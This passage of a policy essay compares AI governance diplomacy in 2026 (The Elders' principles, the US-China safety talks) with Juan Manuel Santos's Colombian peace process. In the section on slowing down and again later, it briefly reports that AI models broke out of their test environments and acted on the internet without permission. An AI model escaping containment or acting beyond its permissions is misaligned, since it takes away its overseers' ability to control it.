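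That minimum is a better account of human control than anything in the declaration, and it addresses the problem of the president with six minutes to decide. Gryazin's choice of forum, the regular talks among the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, is less convincing because their record on disarmament is poor. But those states would give up much less by warning each other about accidents than by disarming.

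### Treaties as proof that agreement is possible

The Elders published their *AI Principles for Leaders* as a group on 21 September 2026. They accused governments of failing to protect people from "existential and other threats", and of letting a small number of mostly private companies in two countries shape the technology. They asked leaders everywhere to hold developers to account, to avoid depending on the industry they regulate, and to reject weapons that select their own targets. They also asked the United States and China to lead in starting negotiations on common AI safety standards.

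The Elders cited nuclear arms control as a political success. They wrote that leaders have restricted nuclear weapons, banned chemical weapons and repaired the ozone layer, so difficult things are possible "with decisive leadership". These examples are a good answer to people who think international control of any powerful technology is hopeless. Whether AI is a similar case depends on why those agreements succeeded.

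The ozone agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, may be the most useful of the three precedents, though The Elders mention it only in passing. Under it, governments phased out industrial chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Private companies made these chemicals, as they make most AI. Poorer countries got more time and, later, money to help them comply, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every UN member state eventually joined. But manufacturers could develop substitutes, and nobody thought refrigerants would decide the balance of power. Similarly, the major powers saw little military value in chemical weapons by the time they banned them. In both cases governments gave up things they could do without, whereas Washington and Beijing each think they need the most capable AI. The precedents are therefore a much better argument for requesting common standards,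 which would let both countries keep their systems, than for requesting a ban.

Starting with the two leading powers also corrects a weakness of the 2023 plan, which could have produced a treaty without them. But either power can stop the process by doing nothing, and everyone else has to wait, although The Elders had called in March for a more inclusive dialogue.

The group's ambitions for an institution have shrunk too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out their current programme, The Elders want governments to work towards "a global norm-setting body". Such a body would write rules, and they don't mention inspections. They describe the governance crisis as a failure of leadership and cooperation, "not a technical challenge". That is only partly right, because verification is also a technical problem.

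### Slowing down

In July Santos signed a declaration that called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". Two months later, the group he chairs wrote that the goal of international cooperation on AI "is not to slow progress".

Different authorship partly explains this, although Santos is associated with both texts. He and Mukwege signed the July text with other conference participants, and The Elders published it on their website but never adopted it as a group.

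The wording is also somewhat open to interpretation. To "enable" a slowdown is to build the means for one, which the laureates said should include verification and independent evaluations. A government could want those means and hope never to use them. The September text concerns the goal of cooperation. A safety standard can delay a product, as happens with new medicines, even if delay isn't its purpose.

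The two positions conflict when a developer has a more capable model and cannot show that it is safe. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, after one had broken out of its test environment and acted without permission on the internet. If governments required every leading developer to do the same, that would be a coordinated slowdown, whatever they called it. The Elders also wrote in September that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens. If they mean that, they would have to accept a slowdown in such a case, which would reconcile the two positions. It would have been clearer to write that cooperation does not aim to slow AI but may sometimes have to.

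They probably chose the softer wording because the American government opposed any restraint on AI development and many poorer countries suspect that safety rules will become a way to deny them the technology. It had no visible effect on the American position. The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### What governments did

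The UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue are the closest the campaign has come to a global institution. The laureates endorsed the panel in July, even though its draft remit covered only non-military AI and so left out the danger that had brought them together.

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council to discuss AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, which is close to what The Elders had requested two days earlier. But Kratsios told the meeting that concern about AI was no reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

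In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A standard written by the United States and China would have to overcome that suspicion.

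The American government was more flexible in private than in public. That same week the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, before receiving Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi spoke beside him about keeping AI under human control.

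After the summit, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that officials were to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. Prescott was unimpressed, saying that the channel might amount to no more than Bessent and He agreeing to answer their phones, and that China had not clearly committed to anything more formal.

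The talks continued anyway. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

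On paper, that goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and comes close to the human control Santos had asked for in July. But "involved" is a weak word, since it covers an officer who presses a button on a machine's advice. The Elders probably did not prompt the talks. The New York meeting came within days of their principles, so officials must have planned it earlier. A likelier cause is that AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer.

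## What Santos's experience of peace negotiations adds

By November 2026 American and Chinese officials were discussing AI safety, and their chances of reaching a lasting agreement depended partly on how they negotiated. Santos knows more about negotiation than about AI. The tenth anniversary of his peace agreement with the FARC fell in the same month, and he spent much of that month explaining how he thinks people make peace.

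### The lessons he draws

On 6 November Santos gave the Nelson Mandela Annual Lecture in Cape Town. The text, The Elders' *From South Africa to Colombia*, starts with his 1996 trip to South Africa to hand over the chair of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. He had presided over the conference as trade minister when it met in Colombia in 1992. He expected a short formality but talked with Mandela for nearly three hours. Santos (2026) recalls in *Nelson Mandela's challenge to a world divided by conflict* that he had watched on television that morning as victims and perpetrators of apartheid confronted one another.

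Mandela told him that Colombia would never take off without peace. Santos says this helped him find his "port of destination", an idea from his time in the navy that a sailor who knows where he is going can use even a headwind. The two men also talked about the courage it takes to imagine a peaceful future in which the enemy has a place. Santos later acted on this during the war, when advisers told him to treat the FARC as adversaries to beat rather than enemies to eliminate and he changed the army's doctrine accordingly, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Santos*, an account of a talk he gave at Stanford University in May 2025. The peace agreement gave the FARC's political party ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms.

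His other lesson is that governments must carry out what they sign. Santos wrote in *My message from South Africa*, a newsletter of 11 November, that half of all peace agreements fail within five years "for lack of implementation", but he gave no source. In 2003, World Bank economists estimated a similar risk, 44 percent, that a country leaving civil war would return to it within five years, but some of them later estimated about 40 percent over ten years. Those estimates also cover wars that ended in victory, and relapses for any reason. The cause Santos gives is harder to establish than the number, because the hatreds that keep governments from implementing an agreement can also restart a war.

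### How the Colombian talks worked

Santos first tried to start a peace process in October 1997, with the novelist Gabriel García Márquez. In *Juan Manuel Santos, un hombre de paz*, Blanc Altemir (2025) describes their plan for a demilitarised zone where the guerrillas would talk to political parties and civil society, but not to the government, followed by an assembly to write a new constitution. President Andrés Pastrana gave the FARC a demilitarised zone about the size of Switzerland and negotiated there on twelve broad topics. The FARC used the zone to rearm, and the talks collapsed in 2002. As president, Santos refused to offer a zone and proposed a much shorter agenda.

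Santos told the Stanford audience that he had studied other peace processes and identified three conditions for success. The guerrillas had to be convinced that they could not win by violence, their leaders had to take part personally, and neighbouring countries had to support the talks so that the FARC could not shelter there.

The army met the first condition by killing several top commanders and reducing the FARC to less than half its peak strength. During this campaign, soldiers who were under pressure to show results, and rewarded for them, murdered civilians and presented them as dead guerrillas. The tribunal set up by the peace agreement has counted 6,402 such victims between 2002 and 2008, a period that includes part of Santos's time as defence minister. As for the neighbours, Santos restored relations with Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, soon after taking office.

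Exploratory contacts began in March 2011. That November the army killed the FARC's leader, Alfonso Cano, but the contacts continued. On 26 August 2012, after six months of secret talks in Havana, the two sides signed a framework agreement with six points: rural development, political participation, ending the fighting, illegal drugs, victims' rights, and implementation and verification. Santos kept the economic system and the future of the armed forces off the agenda.

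Secrecy meant that neither side had to defend the talks before it had something to show for them. Santos still values secrecy. His Mandela lecture was about when silence becomes complicity, but he also said that words spoken too early or in anger can close doors (Kathrada, 2026, *Santos warns against the comfort of silence in Nelson Mandela lecture*). In The Global Observatory's *Staying True to Principles at a Time of Multilateral Crisis* (2025), he said that private diplomacy "often works better than public advocacy".

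The public talks opened in Oslo in October 2012 and moved to Havana the next month. Cuba and Norway served as guarantors. Their diplomats sat in the room, witnessed what each side promised and helped when the talks broke down, but could not enforce anything. When the FARC captured an army general in November 2014, Santos suspended the talks. The guarantors helped arrange the general's release two weeks later, and the talks resumed.

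The war continued during the negotiations. The FARC declared a ceasefire for the first weeks in Havana, but Santos refused to match it and said the army would stop fighting only when there was a final agreement. A two-sided ceasefire took effect on 29 August 2016, five days after the negotiators announced that they had finished.

Santos says the hardest question is how much justice a society will give up for peace. Under the agreement, those most responsible for atrocities avoid prison if they confess fully, and instead spend up to eight years under restrictions, doing work that benefits victims. Sixty victims travelled to Havana to address the negotiators. Santos had assumed that victims would oppose such leniency, but he recalls that most of those he met urged him to continue, so that others would not suffer as they had. He believes that hearing victims gave the process legitimacy, although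 it did not persuade enough voters to approve the agreement.

### After the signature

The government and the FARC signed the agreement in Cartagena on 26 September 2016. Six days later, voters rejected it by 50.2 to 49.8 percent, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of some 13 million. Turnout was below 40 percent. The opposition, led by former president Álvaro Uribe, objected mainly to the lenient sentences and the seats in Congress.

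By 12 November the negotiators had revised the text to take up many of the opposition's arguments. For example, the FARC had to hand over its assets to compensate victims, and the rules on restricting offenders' liberty became more precise. The new text kept the seats and the alternative to prison. Santos sent it to Congress instead of holding a second referendum, and it took effect on 1 December. Going through Congress probably saved the agreement, but it also let opponents say he had overridden the voters. In 2018 Uribe's party won the presidency with Iván Duque, who tried to change the tribunal's rules.

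Disarmament went much better. The UN Security Council authorised a mission of unarmed observers in January 2016, at the request of both sides. Nearly 7,000 fighters gathered in 26 camps, where the UN, the government and the FARC monitored the ceasefire together. The FARC then put its weapons into UN containers in stages. The timetable allowed 180 days from 1 December 2016, and the fighters handed in the last of their personal weapons on 27 June 2017, 28 days late. The UN counted 8,994 weapons in all, including those from hidden caches. But it could count only the weapons it received, much as the IAEA's accounting covers only declared material, and the fighters who rejected the agreement kept their guns.

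In Fix The News' *How To End A War*, an interview from June 2026, Santos said that disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration took nine months, which he called a world record. The disarmament did take nine months, counting from the signing in Cartagena. Reintegration has taken far longer, and Santos says reconciliation may take generations.

Progress on the other promises has been slow. The Kroc Institute, an American research centre that monitors the agreement under its terms, found that after seven years the parties had completed about a third of the 578 commitments and had barely started or not started about half. Violence has grown again in several regions. Santos blames criminal greed and leaders who did too little to implement the agreement. In Universidad de los Andes' *Santos advierte que no ejecutar el acuerdo de paz genera violencia*, from October 2026, he calls young people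 without education or work the "raw material" of the mafias. A month later he told the news agency AFP, in *Colombia violence needs carrot-and-stick approach* (2026), that the current president's attempt to defeat armed groups by force alone would fail.

Santos has an interest in this explanation because it clears the agreement itself of blame. Part of the problem was that the ELN, a smaller guerrilla group, never signed. It competed with FARC dissidents and drug gangs for the areas the FARC had left. Still, the agreement's rural programmes were supposed to bring the state into those areas, so the slow implementation made this problem worse.

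### What he says about AI

Santos connects this experience with AI only in general terms. At Stanford he asked, "How can we do what we did in Colombia on the world stage?", and urged leaders to talk about avoiding nuclear war, controlling climate change and regulating AI. He came closest to a specific link in the Fix The News interview, where he extended the idea of a port from Colombia to the world. He wanted a multilateral system that could deal with four existential threats, one of them AI. He said The Elders had recently brought together experts from countries including Russia, China, the United States and Britain, who all agreed that the world must cooperate to manage AI. He also said China and the United States should sit down and work out how to use AI for everyone's benefit, instead of competing.

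Santos does not say in either place what the agenda would be, who would act as guarantor or how anyone would verify the result. His Doomsday Clock and Vatican speeches both deal with AI but do not mention the Colombian peace process. In September 2026 The Elders appealed to their members' experience in government, which is no more specific. Santos's goal for AI is also much vaguer than his goal for Colombia was. Everyone could tell whether the FARC had stopped fighting and handed in its weapons, but two governments could both claim to be "managing" AI while doing almost nothing.

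Santos cites his multilateral record more readily. He told Fix The News that the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and the environment, began as a Colombian initiative after two young women in his government suggested the idea. He formally proposed the goals in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, and every UN member accepted them in 2015. This is good evidence that a middle-sized country can start a global agreement, and in 2023 The Elders hoped one would do so for AI. But the goals are voluntary and have no inspectors, so governments gave up little by accepting them.

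When powerful countries blocked decisions on climate change, Santos favoured letting willing countries go ahead, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. A country can clear its own minefields even though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Santos did not suggest this approach for AI, where it would work less well because willing countries cannot make frontier AI safe without the countries where companies build it.

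### Where the parallel holds

A detailed comparison between Colombia and AI diplomacy is therefore analysis rather than Santos's own argument. The most useful part of the comparison seems to be the short agenda. American and Chinese officials have discussed incident notices and model testing, which are limited subjects on which both countries could gain. The Elders' public appeals cover so many dangers that they look more like Pastrana's twelve topics than Santos's six. A campaign can reasonably be broader than a negotiation, but Santos's method suggests that The Elders would help negotiators more by pressing for two or three specific measures.

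Colombia's peace process also suggests how talks between two powers could include the wider participation that The Elders want. Only the government and the FARC negotiated, but victims addressed them and the public could send in proposals. Washington and Beijing could similarly hear from poorer countries and people harmed by AI without giving them a veto.

A guarantor country that both governments trust, perhaps Singapore, could also help by hosting talks and passing on explanations after an AI incident, when each side might suspect the other of an attack. Like Cuba and Norway, it could do this without power over either party, but it would need enough expertise to judge whether an explanation was plausible, and much of that expertise is in American and Chinese companies.

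Verification in stages would let two rivals start before they trust each other. They could first share incident reports, then test results, and later admit inspectors to a few data centres, with each step depending on the one before. The comparison with handing in weapons works for chips but not for models, because a developer can copy a model.

### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference concerns Santos's first condition. The Colombian war killed at least 220,000 people, and by 2012 the FARC had little hope of winning it. Mediators call this a mutually hurting stalemate, in which both sides are suffering and neither expects to win. The United States and China are not in such a stalemate over AI, since both profit from the technology and each can still hope to lead. But a near miss might change their minds. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set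 up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests, although neither had lost a war. The AI incidents of 2026 may have had a similar but milder effect.

Santos could also keep fighting during the talks without making peace impossible. More people died in the extra years of war, but the FARC did not grow stronger. The same approach is attractive for AI because neither government would have to pause development before negotiating. But if one side gains a decisive lead during the talks, it may lose interest in an agreement, and if a developer loses control of a dangerous system, an agreement may come too late.

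The FARC had a chain of command, so its leaders could order thousands of fighters into camps. Trump and Xi have met in person, which formally satisfies Santos's second condition, but neither has that kind of authority over AI developers. His third condition, support from the neighbours, would require other countries to turn away developers who wanted to escape the rules. Otherwise those developers could take the place of the ones who complied, as other armed groups took the FARC's place in Colombia.

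The terms of the Colombian agreement are a poor model for an AI agreement. Only the FARC guerrillas had to disarm, not the army. They accepted this because they were losing and got seats in Congress and lighter sentences in return. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the FARC's part in such a bargain, so the mutual limits in the old American–Russian treaties are a better guide to the possible terms of an AI agreement. Colombia is more useful as a guide to starting talks and keeping them going.

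Santos's experience is also a warning that a signed agreement may not last. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. A political understanding between Trump and Xi needs no vote, but the next president could easily drop it. The part of the Colombian agreement that survived best was completed early. The FARC had handed in its weapons a year before Duque took office, and he could not reverse that. Most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed is easier to reverse. For example, a government can stop reporting AI incidents even after doing so for years.
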